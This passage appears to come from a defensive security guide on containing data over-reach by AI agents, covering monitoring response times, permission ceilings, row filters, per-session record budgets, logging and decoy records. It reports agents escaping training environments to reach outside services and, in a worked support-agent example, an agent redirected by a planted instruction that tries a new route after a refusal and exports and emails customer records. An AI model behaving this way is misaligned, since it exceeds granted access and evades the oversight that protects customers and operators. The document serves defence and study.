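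People are slower than agents, but they can sometimes still act in time. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the breach, which would have left plenty of time for a person to act. Replaying a known incident is a fairly easy test, but it shows that human review can work when an agent takes a long time to reach the data.

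Outside attackers leave less time. In Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), the fastest intrusions went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes. According to KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, that figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, and the report is based on more than 750 cases. An analyst can still interrupt a 72-minute intrusion, but has almost no chance of stopping a 200-second export that uses access the agent already has.

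However, automating the response can result in fewer attacks being contained. Canale compared policies for responding to 73 simulated attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 attacks, after a median of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could isolate suspects immediately and close alerts it considered benign, they contained only 17, after a median of 8.9 minutes. The automatic policy needed 6 human reviews a day instead of 76, but it took about 16 actions a day, two of which were wrongful. The share of wrongful actions would probably be much higher in a real company, because the simulation contained far more attacks than a real network does.

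Even 8.9 minutes would have been too slow for the support agent. But the fall from 32 contained attacks to 17 is more worrying. Canale attributes it partly to attacks that the model dismissed. A company could let software pause sessions without letting it dismiss alerts, and send every unresolved alert to a person. Canale didn't test that combination, which would take more of the analysts' time.

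Another objection is that much of the data agents read is harmless. An agent that downloads a public product catalogue too many times may waste computing power but causes little damage, and the cost rule already accounts for this. If the preventable loss is $100 and a wrongful pause costs $50, the company should pause the session only if it is at least 33% likely to be harmful. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* allows a different threshold for each case when costs vary, and a company could set one for each kind of data. It would need to know which data its agents can reach, which is a real burden. A single limit for every table would be simpler, but it would stop harmless work or permit serious losses.

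The hardest objection to answer is that people learn to ignore a system that is often wrong. At the 0.0025% threshold, 39,999 of every 40,000 pauses would be wrongful. Unlike an alert, a pause takes effect even if everyone ignores it. But users who see repeated wrongful pauses will approve every request to continue, and managers will add exceptions or switch the control off. The $50 in the example covers only one customer's delay, so it understates the cost of a wrongful pause that also makes people less likely to respect the next one.

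Experts can also become too ready to dismiss warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some flawed training environments as false positives after automated monitors flagged them, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This weakens the assumption that waiting for a person produces the right decision, though it also suggests that more false positives would make matters worse. A company therefore has a stronger case for starting with a pause that few legitimate sessions trigger, even if it calculates that it could tolerate many more.

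### Two rules in use

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their procedures after agents went beyond their tests in the summer of 2026, but they gave people different roles. OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If responders can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

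The main change is that staff must now pause a suspicious run unless they can rule out a real problem. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule is a considerable improvement, but a person still has to act, and if notification and review each take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes before the pause. That might be just soon enough to interrupt a 72-minute intrusion, but the support agent would have finished its export long before then.

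An incident on 20 September shows that quick review doesn't guarantee quick containment. An agent in a training environment used a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions to reach a public chatbot. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule had applied and staff had followed it, they would have paused the run about 45 minutes after the agent got out.

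OpenAI revised its intervention procedures after the incident. It also found that some alerts had led to the wrong conclusion because an agent's failure to get the information it wanted counted as a sign that it hadn't reached the outside, even though its requests had gone out. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had already said that it was building software to end a test run if the people paged didn't respond quickly. This would cap the decision delay when nobody answers, but not when somebody answers and hesitates.

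In its internal cybersecurity tests, Anthropic uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape or aggressively probe the test environment. If the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and only then alerts a person. Anthropic has put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it. Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each run continuously, and to end the run and notify a person if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

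For stopping a fast download, Anthropic's order is clearly better, because a call that the classifier correctly blocks loses no data. But Anthropic uses it in an unusually favourable setting. Wrongly ending a test run wastes some computing time and frustrates a researcher, whereas wrongly ending a support session leaves a customer without an answer. A ban on internet access during a test also sets a much clearer limit on the agent than a request to find out why a customer is unhappy. Anthropic's announcement gives no rate of wrongful stops, so it offers little guidance on how the classifier would perform in ordinary office work.

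OpenAI also uses inline checks in some products. In Codex, its coding agent, an optional "auto-review" mode has another model examine tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and either block a risky call or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it tested. To protect its customer database, a company would have to check more than requests for elevated permissions, because the support agent already has permission to use the export call and may never ask for more. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes broader monitoring that covers all the model's tool-using work for outside customers, but this doesn't establish that software can stop a call in time.

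Most current advice combines automatic and human decisions. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends circuit breakers that suspend an agent without human confirmation when it crosses a threshold. It also recommends requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions, however confident the software is. These recommendations are compatible because the agent waits in both cases, so an analyst's delay doesn't add to the loss. AWS's *Agentic security* likewise recommends containing some behaviour immediately and leaving other cases to human judgment.

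In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes a similar division: OpenAI is connecting more of its detections to "bounded automated responses" while keeping people responsible for the highest-impact decisions. For the support agent, software would refuse an export or pause one session at a cost of $50, and a person would decide whether to stop every session at a cost of $20,000. Brockman advises other companies to start with AI that only recommends what to do about old alerts, then have it review live ones, and eventually let it close narrowly defined false positives automatically. The last step deserves particular caution because the language models in Canale's experiments wrongly dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attacks they reviewed when no stricter policy limited what they could close.

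## Limits that hold without any detection

All the cut-offs described so far depend on software or a person recognising that something is wrong, and faster detection helps by shortening the delays in the loss formula. A company can also limit the damage in advance by capping the download rate or the number of records a session can reach. These caps work even if nobody notices the download.

A sensible order for the support agent is to lower its permission ceiling, filter the records each session can retrieve, make its credentials expire, give it a budget of records and then require separate approval for bulk exports. The first three steps mostly use features that database and login products already have. The budget needs software that counts the records each session reads, and the approval step achieves little until the budget exists.

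### What the May 2026 guidance asks for

In joint guidance announced on 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data (CISA, 2026). They say an agent should have access only to the resources and operations its task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. Its credentials should expire when the task is complete, and a central service should check its authorisation at every request.

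In one of the guidance's scenarios, an agent much like the support agent sorts customers' tickets and retrieves their account details. The company adds an outside scheduling component, gives it broad access at start-up and never rechecks that decision. An attacker who compromises the component can then use sensitive account functions, because the agent relies on the old authorisation.

The agencies also want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The guidance recommends rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones, but it doesn't suggest a cap on the number of records an agent may read. This omission matters because a company could follow most of the advice and still leave an entire customer table open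 to one session. The agencies do say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would rule out the support agent.

### A lower ceiling for agents than for users

Snowflake's release note *Sep 3, 2026* (2026) announces the general availability of Restricted Session Scopes, which limit the privileges that an agent inherits from its user. An administrator lists the operations, databases and roles that agents may use, and Snowflake allows an action only if both the list and the user's own roles permit it. The user's access outside agent sessions doesn't change.

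Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes three ways to apply the ceiling. An administrator can set it for the whole account or for particular users, a user can restrict a single chat, and an application can attach it to the access token it obtains for an agent. The agent can't loosen the ceiling from within its session.

The company could use this to limit the support agent to reading the customer database. That would protect payroll and sales data, but not the 200,000 customer records, because permission to read a table covers every row in it. Snowflake reports that several early customers let agents read everywhere and write only to a test database. This stops an agent from deleting a production table but not from copying one.

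The ceiling also has gaps that an administrator could easily miss:

- Snowflake doesn't recognise an agent that connects with an ordinary key pair or personal access token, unless it uses a special type of account for agents. A ceiling set by an administrator's policy won't apply to it, though one attached to a delegated token will.
- A policy for one user completely replaces the account-wide policy. If the user's policy sets no ceiling, that user's agents have full access.
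- Blocking a role doesn't remove the privileges that a permitted role inherits from it.
- Some stored procedures, which are programs kept in the database, run with their owner's rights. An agent that may run them can change data it is otherwise only allowed to read.

A ceiling can also vary with the task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 600 written tasks for an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. Compared with granting everything, a fixed ceiling for each department cut risk-weighted permissions by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that predicted each task's needs from its description raised the reduction to 84.4%. However, 21 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, about twice the limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use.

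A quarter of the permissions the model granted unnecessarily were for reading databases. Even a perfect model would have to let the support agent read databases, since nearly every ticket requires a lookup. Choosing permissions by task is more useful for an agent whose tasks vary widely.

### Filtering records at retrieval

A row filter limits which records in a table a session can reach. Snowflake's *Multi-tenancy for Cortex Agents* describes a method in which the application that starts the agent sets an attribute for the session, such as a sales region. When the agent queries the table, the database returns only the rows that match the attribute. The agent can't change the attribute with a query, code or a tool.

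The company could use the customer account on the open ticket as the attribute. An export would then return only that account's records, even if a planted instruction told the agent to export everyone's. The application must take the account from the ticketing system rather than let the model choose it, because an attacker could influence the model's choice through the same planted instruction.

A filter that admits only records about the person who wrote in would break most sessions, because the support agent reads a median of 12 records per session. Some of the other records may belong to the same household or business, and the filter can include those. Others may be near matches that the agent opens when a customer gives no account number, and the company could replace these reads with a search tool that returns only names and postcodes. A manager's request to find out why customers are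 unhappy has no account to filter by, so it needs a different limit.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for systems that retrieve documents for language models, finds that checking access late in the process is far riskier than checking it early. It cites a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which row-level rules in the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If the 0.2% is a share of queries, the leaks fell from two to none, which is weak evidence by itself. The better argument for early filtering is that a model can't disclose a row it never received. But the survey warns that preventing unauthorised retrieval does nothing about users who have permission to see the data.

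Some tickets involve more than one person. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a system should check the permissions of everyone involved, including people copied on an email, before any content reaches the model. If a customer copies a neighbour into a ticket, the support agent should retrieve only what both are allowed to see.

Companies can filter columns as well as rows. Snowflake's *Agent identity* describes rules that hide a sensitive column whenever an agent is active, even if the user is allowed to see it. An export of 200,000 names without payment details would still be serious, but each record would be worth less to a thief.

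### Credentials that expire with the session

*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) proposes tying an agent's permissions to a task the user has authorised. An agent registering its user for an app could read emails that might contain a verification code, but couldn't send or forward any. The system would withdraw the permission automatically once registration was complete.

Short-lived tokens also limit an agent's access, without anyone having to revoke them. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* gives five minutes as an example lifetime. Each token works for only one resource, and the agent needs a new one for every action.

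Token expiry mainly limits how long stolen or forgotten access remains useful, and a company shouldn't count on it to limit how much data an agent takes. A thief who finds a five-minute token in a log the next day can't use it. But the support agent can copy the database in 200 seconds, before that token expires, and even a one-minute token would let it copy 60,000 records.

Requiring a new token for each action helps more, because the login service can refuse to issue one. The support agent's export takes 1,000 calls, so it would need 1,000 tokens. The service could stop issuing them after the first few, but only if it tracked how many it had already issued.

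### A budget for each session

A data budget limits the total that a session can read. Capping each call isn't enough. *memorywire* (2026), a format for storing and retrieving agents' memories, allows at most 1,000 items per call but doesn't limit the number of calls, so a caller with the right identifier can extract everything in pieces. The next version is planned to add budgets for each agent.

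Rules that check queries one at a time have the same weakness. In *FactGate*, Wu (2026) ran a scripted sequence of 100 queries against a database. Row-level rules allowed all 100, since each was permitted on its own. A budget covering the whole task allowed 36 and refused the 37th. Wu had set the budget at 70% of what the sequence needed, so a refusal was certain. The test shows that the budget is enforced, but not that its size would suit real work.

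A common way to build a budget is a *token bucket*, whose tokens are units of allowance and have nothing to do with access tokens. Each session starts with *b* units and gains *r* units a minute, but never holds more than *b*. Reading a record uses one unit. If the bucket holds too few, the software delays or refuses the call. In any *t* minutes, the session can spend at most the *b* units it might hold at the start plus the *r* × *t* units it gains:

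> records read ≤ *b* + *r* × *t*

With *b* = 60 and *r* = 10 a minute, the support agent can read at most 110 records in five minutes and 260 in a full 20-minute session. Without a session time limit, copying the whole database would take 19,994 minutes, or nearly 14 days. At $10 a record, the worst 20-minute session would cost the company $2,600 instead of $2,000,000.

The limit would barely slow ordinary work. The 99% of sessions that read 60 records or fewer would never wait, however fast they read. The other 50 or so sessions a day might have to wait. For example, a session that needed 150 records at once would get 60 immediately and the last one after nine minutes. Only sessions that needed more than 260 records in 20 minutes couldn't finish, and there would be at most about five of those a day. The exact values of *b* and *r* should come from the agent's baseline.

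The export call has to change, however. It returns 200 records, but the bucket never holds more than 60 units, so the software would always refuse it. Letting the balance fall below zero would release all 200 records at once and break the limit in the formula. The call must instead return pages of no more than 60 records, and smaller pages are more practical. With pages of ten, a session could read six at once and then one a minute. The software must also deduct the units before releasing a page, in a single step that other calls can't interrupt. Otherwise, it could check five simultaneous calls against the same 60 units and release 300 records.

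Counting rows is an imperfect measure of what an agent has learned. Wu points out that a query can read millions of rows and return one, such as an average. Rereading a record also uses up a simple row budget without revealing anything new. FactGate instead tracks which facts a task has obtained and counts only new ones against the budget. This made queries 21.8 to 144 times slower in Wu's tests. The largest slowdown took a query from 0.9 to 130 milliseconds, a delay no customer would notice.

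FactGate's more important restrictions are that it accepted only 22 of 40 new queries written by a language model and that it works on published copies of data, not a live database. The support agent mostly looks up individual customers, so counting records is good enough.

### Budgets across many sessions

Session budgets don't limit the agent as a whole. About 70 support sessions run at any moment, and together they could take 7,700 records in five minutes. If new sessions replaced them every 20 minutes, they could copy the database in about 3 hours and 40 minutes. An attacker who could start sessions freely might need less time. Each new session starts with 60 units, so 3,334 sessions would be enough to copy the database, fewer than the 5,000 the company runs on an ordinary day.

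Wu acknowledges a similar weakness in FactGate, which gives a second approved task on the same data a new budget. An agent can't get more data by delegating, though, because subtasks share the budget of the task that created them.

The company therefore also needs a bucket for each user and another for the whole agent, and every read should use a unit from each. If one customer opens 50 tickets at once, session budgets alone would let those tickets yield up to 5,500 records in five minutes. Adding a user bucket the same size as a session's would limit the total to 110.

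The agent-wide bucket can't be nearly as tight, because it has to cover all legitimate work. At 70 records a minute, the support agent reads about 100,000 a day, or half the database. If its bucket held 1,000 units and gained 140 a minute, twice the average, copying the whole database would take almost 24 hours. That would give people time to notice but wouldn't stop a patient attacker from finishing. Busy hours might require an even higher limit. An empty bucket would also make every customer wait, so an attacker controlling many sessions could halt support.

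### Approval for bulk exports and other exceptions

With small pages and a tight budget, the support agent can't do a large job in reasonable time, so the company needs a separate export tool that runs only after a person approves the job. The approval should specify the table, the maximum number of records, the destination and an expiry time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly recommends that access for high-stakes work last only as long as the task and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. An agent that delegates part of the work should pass on only the access that part needs.

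The person approving the job can tell whether it is a migration someone ordered or a search for one misspelt name, which a counter cannot do. But approval would achieve little without a budget, because an agent that could look up five single records a second could copy the database in about 11 hours without using the export tool.

Most of these limits would obstruct a legitimate migration of all 200,000 records unless the company made exceptions:

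| Limit | Effect on the migration | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Permission ceiling | The agent can't write to the new database | Add that database to the ceiling for this job |
| Row filter | The agent sees only one account | Set an attribute that covers the whole table |
| Five-minute token | A 200-second export finishes, but a slower one stops partway | Issue new tokens while the approved job is open |
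| Session budget | The agent gets 260 records in 20 minutes | Give the job its own budget of 200,000 records |
| Export approval | The job waits for a person | Approve planned jobs in advance |

Each exception should apply to one job and end with it. Raising the support agent's ordinary budget would be easier, but every later session would have the higher limit, including any that an attacker controlled. The job also needs a way to resume after a fault. If it failed after 150,000 records and restarted from the beginning, a simple counter would include the first attempt and stop the job 50,000 records into the second.

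People who receive too many approval requests will approve them without looking. Asking for approval whenever a support session passed 60 records would produce about 50 requests a day, compared with at most about five if approval were required only when a session needed more than 260. One approval could cover a nightly export for a month, as long as the query, record limit and destination stay the same.

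## What to record and which signals show over-reach

A budget stops a session at a fixed number of records, but it doesn't show whether the session belongs to a customer with many accounts or a thief who stays just under the limit. To tell them apart, a company needs to log every tool call, including the successful ones. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists logging only errors as a common mistake. That mistake would be serious here because an agent that reads too much does so mostly through successful calls.

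### The event record

Each event in the log describes one tool call.

| Field | Signal lost without it |
|---|---|
| Session | The total that one run has read |
| Agent | Departures from what this kind of agent normally does |
| User on whose behalf it acts | One person spreading a download over many sessions |
| Task | Reads that have nothing to do with the work |
| Tool | A switch from single lookups to bulk export |
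| Arguments | Stepping through customer numbers or pages |
| Records and bytes returned | Volume |
| Sensitivity of the data | A small read of passwords or payment details |
| Destination | Data going somewhere new |
| Time | Rate, and the order of events |
| Outcome | Refusals, and what the agent tried next |

The company needs to count both records and bytes because either count can mislead by itself. One file that OpenAI's agents copied from Hugging Face was 731 megabytes, but it would have added only one to a count of files.

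The task field takes the most work. For the support agent, the software that starts each session can add the ticket number and the customer's account to every event. As with the row filter, the model shouldn't supply these values.

Standard logging tools leave out much of this by default. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and the call's identifier for each tool call. Developers have to opt in to recording arguments and results, and there is no separate field for the number of records returned. With the default settings, the log of a full export by the support agent would contain 1,000 lines naming the export tool but would not show that each call returned 200 records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*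 calls for a conversation identifier only when the software has one readily available, so the company may have to add its own session label.

AWS's suggested fields also lack a record count, though they include the session, the outcome and the agent's reasons for a decision. A count takes almost no space and reveals nothing about any particular customer, so it is worth adding to any format.

### The privacy cost of the log

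A log that stores full results becomes a second copy of the data it is supposed to protect. The support agent reads about 100,000 records a day, so after two days the log could contain as many records as the database, though many would be repeats. If the agent exported everything, the log would also contain everything.

OpenTelemetry advises against capturing model inputs and outputs by default. For production systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing this content separately with its own access controls and logging only a reference to it. AWS recommends removing personal data before writing the log, because once the log contains personal data, every use of it raises a data protection concern.

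If the company removes customer numbers from the session records, however, a monitor can't count how many different customers a session looked up. The company can instead replace each number with a keyed hash, a code that is always the same for a given customer but that nobody can trace back without a secret key. The monitor can then still count distinct customers, but it can't see whether a session stepped through consecutive numbers, so the software has to check for that before replacing the numbers.

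AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. OpenAI documented its agent's visit to the Medicare portal roughly eight weeks afterwards, when a 30-day log would already have been deleted. AWS also recommends storing compliance logs where no one can alter them, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to have no write access to logs. But if redaction misses any customer details, they will stay in unalterable storage until the retention period ends.

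When an agent acts for an employee, the log also records that employee's questions and working hours, which is a good reason to limit who can search it by employee name.

### Where to collect events

| Collection point | What it can record | What it misses | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | Task, plan, arguments and results | Stolen tokens used elsewhere, and programs the agent leaves behind | Yes, if the software cooperates |
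| Gateway between agent and tools | Every call through it, with arguments and results | Calls that go around it | Yes, before a call runs or a result reaches the agent |
| Data store | Every query, whoever sends it | The task, and what happens to the data later | Yes, through permissions and row filters |
| Network | Destination, bytes and time | Record counts and encrypted contents | Yes, by destination or volume |

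*BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes a platform that collects events from the agent's own software, including its plan, tool calls, web addresses and refusals. An operator can order an agent to stop, but the agent's software has to fetch the order and carry it out, so the platform can't stop an agent that has lost its connection.

Logs from the agent's software also miss much of what happens outside it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a script to run an hour later. The agent's log includes the scheduling but not the script's later connection to an attacker's machine. A thief who uses the agent's token from another computer leaves no trace in this log.

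A gateway is a server that passes calls from agents to tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a gateway that checks each request against a company's rules before allowing access to a tool. AWS says developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation policies. A gateway is the best place for an inline check on the support agent, because it receives each call's arguments before the call runs and can count records before releasing them. But an agent that can run its own commands and has a database password could bypass the gateway, so the database should accept the agent's connections only from the gateway.

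The database's own logs cover everyone with a valid credential, including anyone who stole one. Snowflake records the rows and bytes in each query's result, and Snowflake's *Access History* lists the tables and columns that each statement used. These logs are good for investigations but arrive too late for an automatic cut-off. According to Snowflake's *Account Usage*, most of its usage views can lag by up to two hours, and the maximum for the others ranges from 45 minutes to three hours. In two hours, the support agent could copy its database 36 times.

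Network monitoring shows where data goes, but an agent can send data out through a service the company already allows. Ben Naim (2026), in *How to Detect AI-Mediated Data Exfiltration in the Cloud*, describes a hypothetical support agent that emails out a summary of 2,400 customer records. The message is only 28 kilobytes and goes through the usual email service. Software that searches outgoing traffic for patterns such as card numbers could also miss it, because the agent has rewritten the data as prose. The weakness is real, although Ben Naim works for ARMO, which sells a monitoring product meant to address it.

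For agents that run commands on a computer, the operating system is another useful place to collect records. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, which runs small programs safely inside the operating system's core, to record both an agent's encrypted traffic and its actions on the machine. AgentLoupe also labels the files an agent writes, and any program that later opens one inherits its label. AgentLoupe made three coding tasks take 4.5% to 8% longer. Bao and colleagues used it to trace the delayed script back to the original request, but they tested only two scenarios and haven't measured how often the labels are wrong.

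The company with the support agent should count records at the gateway and compare the totals with the database's log. The Australian guidance similarly recommends independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. A query in the database log with no matching call at the gateway probably means someone is using the agent's credential from elsewhere, unless the gateway has lost an event.

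### Signals and their innocent explanations

Volume is the total a session has read, and rate is how fast it reads. Both are easy to measure and directly related to how much data is lost. For the support agent, even one export call would stand out. But a migration ordered by the database's owner would look the same, and a business customer with 180 accounts could push a legitimate session past 150 records. Setting a threshold for signals like these requires a baseline.

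Breadth is the number of different customers, tables or folders a session reads. Opening 60 customers' records once each is more worrying than opening one customer's record 60 times. In Ben Naim's example, the support agent queries a customer table it has never used before. But a table may also look new because engineers renamed it, so the monitor should have a list of recent system changes.

Enumeration means stepping through identifiers or pages, such as customers 48213, 48214 and 48215. It can reveal over-reach while the volume is still small. A support session that reads 12 consecutive customers has the median volume, but hardly any ticket would require it. Some enumeration is legitimate. An agent might try a few neighbouring numbers because a customer mistyped a digit, or page through one customer's long invoice history. The monitor should treat pages of one person's invoices differently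 from pages of the customer table. An attacker can hide the pattern by reading in random order, but the session's breadth will still grow.

A mismatch with the task can be as simple as reading records that don't belong to the customer on the ticket. Toruk's platform compares the tools an agent planned to use with the ones it called. The comparison is useful only if the agent writes its plan before reading anything an outsider could have written. If the agent plans after reading a ticket that tells it to export everything, its plan will include the export and the comparison will show no mismatch. Plans also change for good reasons, for example when a customer's bill turns out to depend on a partner's account. In such cases, having a model review the whole session can be more accurate than comparing tool names.

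A single refused tool call means little, but it matters more if the agent then tries another way, such as using a more powerful tool or another account's credential. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises monitoring failed tool calls, unauthorised tool use and the sequence of an agent's actions. The log should distinguish calls that the system forbade from calls that failed because of a fault. If calls are suddenly refused in every session, an administrator has probably broken a permission setting.

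Unusual credential use includes a token arriving from a new machine, or an agent using a credential issued for something else, as the agent at PocketOS did. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection builds a baseline for each agent and has six detections:

- access to unfamiliar resources
- a spike in sign-ins
- failed attempts to reach resources the agent isn't authorised to use
- a sign-in on behalf of a user whose own account is at risk
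- an administrator's confirmation that the agent is compromised
- activity that matches attack patterns known to Microsoft

All six run offline, so Microsoft assesses the activity afterwards. They can lead to a block on the agent's later access but are unsuitable for interrupting a 200-second export. A rush of tickets after a billing error could also cause a spike in sign-ins.

An agent may also gather data in one place, compress it and send it to a new destination. In Ben Naim's example, the agent's emails normally contain 200 to 800 bytes, so the 28-kilobyte message is at least 35 times the usual size. The agent also sends it straight after reading the unfamiliar table, without first saving a reply to the ticket as usual. Ben Naim treats three or more such departures from normal behavior in quick succession as an active attack. The rule is reasonable, but he gives no false-alarm rate. If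 a customer asks for a copy of everything the company holds about them, the agent could run an unfamiliar query, create a large file and email it to an outside address.

### Decoy records

A decoy record describes an invented customer whose details no task needs. It is a type of trap called a honeytoken, which can also be a fake account, file or credential. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the idea.

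Suppose the company adds 200 decoys to its 200,000 real customers and spaces them evenly. An export in order of customer number will reach one within about 1,000 records, or one second. Decoys can also expose a download spread over many sessions. If an attacker takes 60 random records from each session to stay within the budget, each session has about a 6% chance of including a decoy. On average, the attacker would retrieve a decoy after about 17 sessions, or 1,000 records.

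Whether an agent takes the bait depends on where it is. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, asked small language models to get records out of a mock system that was leaking a real key. In two exploratory runs with decoys placed beside the route to the data, the agent ignored them, used the real key and exported the records in six calls. Ghifiardi then ran a larger test with a different model, in three versions of the system:

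| What the agent found | Sessions that exported records | Sessions in which the agent lost access |
|---|---|---|
| The leaked real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| No key | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A decoy key in place of the real one | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented the exports, and the decoy added a way to identify the offending agent. Decoy records inside the customer table are well placed to do this because an export of the table can't avoid them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise and avoid decoy systems, but an agent exporting whole pages receives a decoy record before it can judge whether the customer is real.

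A decoy can also trigger a fast response. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a login to a fake service led to a refused export within 303 milliseconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The support agent could read about 300 records in those 303 milliseconds. This was a single measurement in a small laboratory system, so a company shouldn't expect the same speed from its own system.

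Legitimate agents can use a decoy by mistake, although the usual argument for decoys is that legitimate users never touch them. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, an agent doing legitimate work had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy key and lost access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends limited, reversible responses, such as revoking access for 15 minutes. For the support agent, the most likely accident is a surname search that returns a decoy among the near matches, so decoys should have names that no real customer shares. Backups and approved exports will read every decoy, so they need an exemption.

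Decoys can protect credentials as well. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that puts fake credentials in the text the model can read and keeps the real ones in the software that runs its tools. A fake credential in the model's output is a sign of a leak. However, the prototype doesn't cover credentials sent in the arguments of tool calls, where agents often use them.

### Different signals for different agents

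Generic thresholds either raise false alarms or miss real problems, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*. For a support agent, it suggests tracking outbound email and retrievals across customers; for a coding agent, code commits and commands; and for a data-analysis agent, queries and joins between tables.

A support agent usually deals with one customer at a time, so a growing number of unrelated customers is a good warning sign. A coding agent may open thousands of files to understand a project, so volume is a nearly useless signal. The number of commits (saved code changes) it makes is also a poor measure of what it reads. Better signals are access to files that contain passwords, access to repositories outside the project, and uploads to new places. For the coding assistant that leaked production passwords, the log would have needed the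 sensitivity field. AWS's Macie service, which inspects stored files for personal data and credentials, could help fill in that field.

A data-analysis agent may legitimately need to scan all 200,000 customer records to calculate an average bill, so the number of rows in the result is a better signal of over-reach than the number scanned. An unfamiliar join can also be a signal, even when the result is small, especially if it attaches names to payroll or medical data. But it may only mean that an analyst has asked a new question.

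### What Google's detectors cover

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists 49 detectors for agents that run on Google's platform, all of them in preview. Of these, 35 check the agent's environment for things such as malicious programs, password searches, file-copying tools and escape attempts. The other 14 analyse logs for signs such as port scanning, repeated permission refusals and suspicious creation of access tokens.

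Five of the log detectors concern exfiltration from Google's databases. They flag attempts to cross a protected boundary and data saved to a public or outside location. None counts the records an agent reads. If the support agent exported its whole database to one of the company's own private servers, no detector on the list is designed to detect it.

The default severity ratings also need checking. Google rates copying BigQuery data to an outside table as high severity, but extracting it to an outside storage bucket as low severity. A company that cuts off agents only after high-severity findings would let the extraction continue. The process that monitors the agent's environment can take up to a minute to start, long enough for the support agent to read 60,000 records. Google Cloud's detectors are better suited to catching an attacker who has taken over an agent than an agent that misuses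 the access it already has.

### Eight events from one session

Suppose the company keeps a full log but hasn't yet set a record budget. The events below come from one support session, in which customer 48213 asked on ticket 9071 why last month's bill went up.

| Line | Time | Call | Records | Size | Sensitivity | Destination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05.0 | Look up customer 48213 | 1 | 2 kB | Personal | Agent | Allowed |
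| 2 | 14:02:31.0 | Search for surname Harlow | 9 | 18 kB | Personal | Agent | Allowed |
| 3 | 14:03:10.0 | Read payment-card table | 0 | 0 kB | Payment | Agent | Refused |
| 4 | 14:03:12.0 | Export customers, page 1 | 200 | 400 kB | Personal | Agent | Allowed |
| 5 | 14:03:12.2 | Export customers, page 2 | 200 | 400 kB | Personal | Agent | Allowed, 1 decoy |
| 6 | 14:03:12.4 | Export customers, page 3 | 200 | 400 kB | Personal | Agent | Allowed |
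| 7 | 14:03:13.1 | Compress exported records | 600 | 300 kB | Personal | Company server | Allowed |
| 8 | 14:03:14.6 | Email the compressed file | 600 | 300 kB | Personal | New outside address | Allowed |

Line 1 is exactly what the ticket requires. Line 2 adds breadth, but the customer may share a bill with another Harlow, and the session's total of 10 records is still below the median. The refusal on line 3 could be innocent, since the agent may have wanted to check which card the company charged. A monitor should keep the refusal in the session's history and let the agent continue.

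On line 4, two seconds after the refusal, the agent calls the export tool. This brings the session's total to 210 records, and a question about one bill doesn't require the records of 200 other customers. Volume, task mismatch and a new route after a refusal now all suggest over-reach, so this is the right place to stop the session. An inline check with a 150-record limit would have blocked the call.

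In line 5, the agent moves to the next page and receives a decoy. This strengthens the evidence, but waiting for it has let the agent take another 200 records. In line 6, the agent takes 200 more, which adds almost nothing to the evidence.

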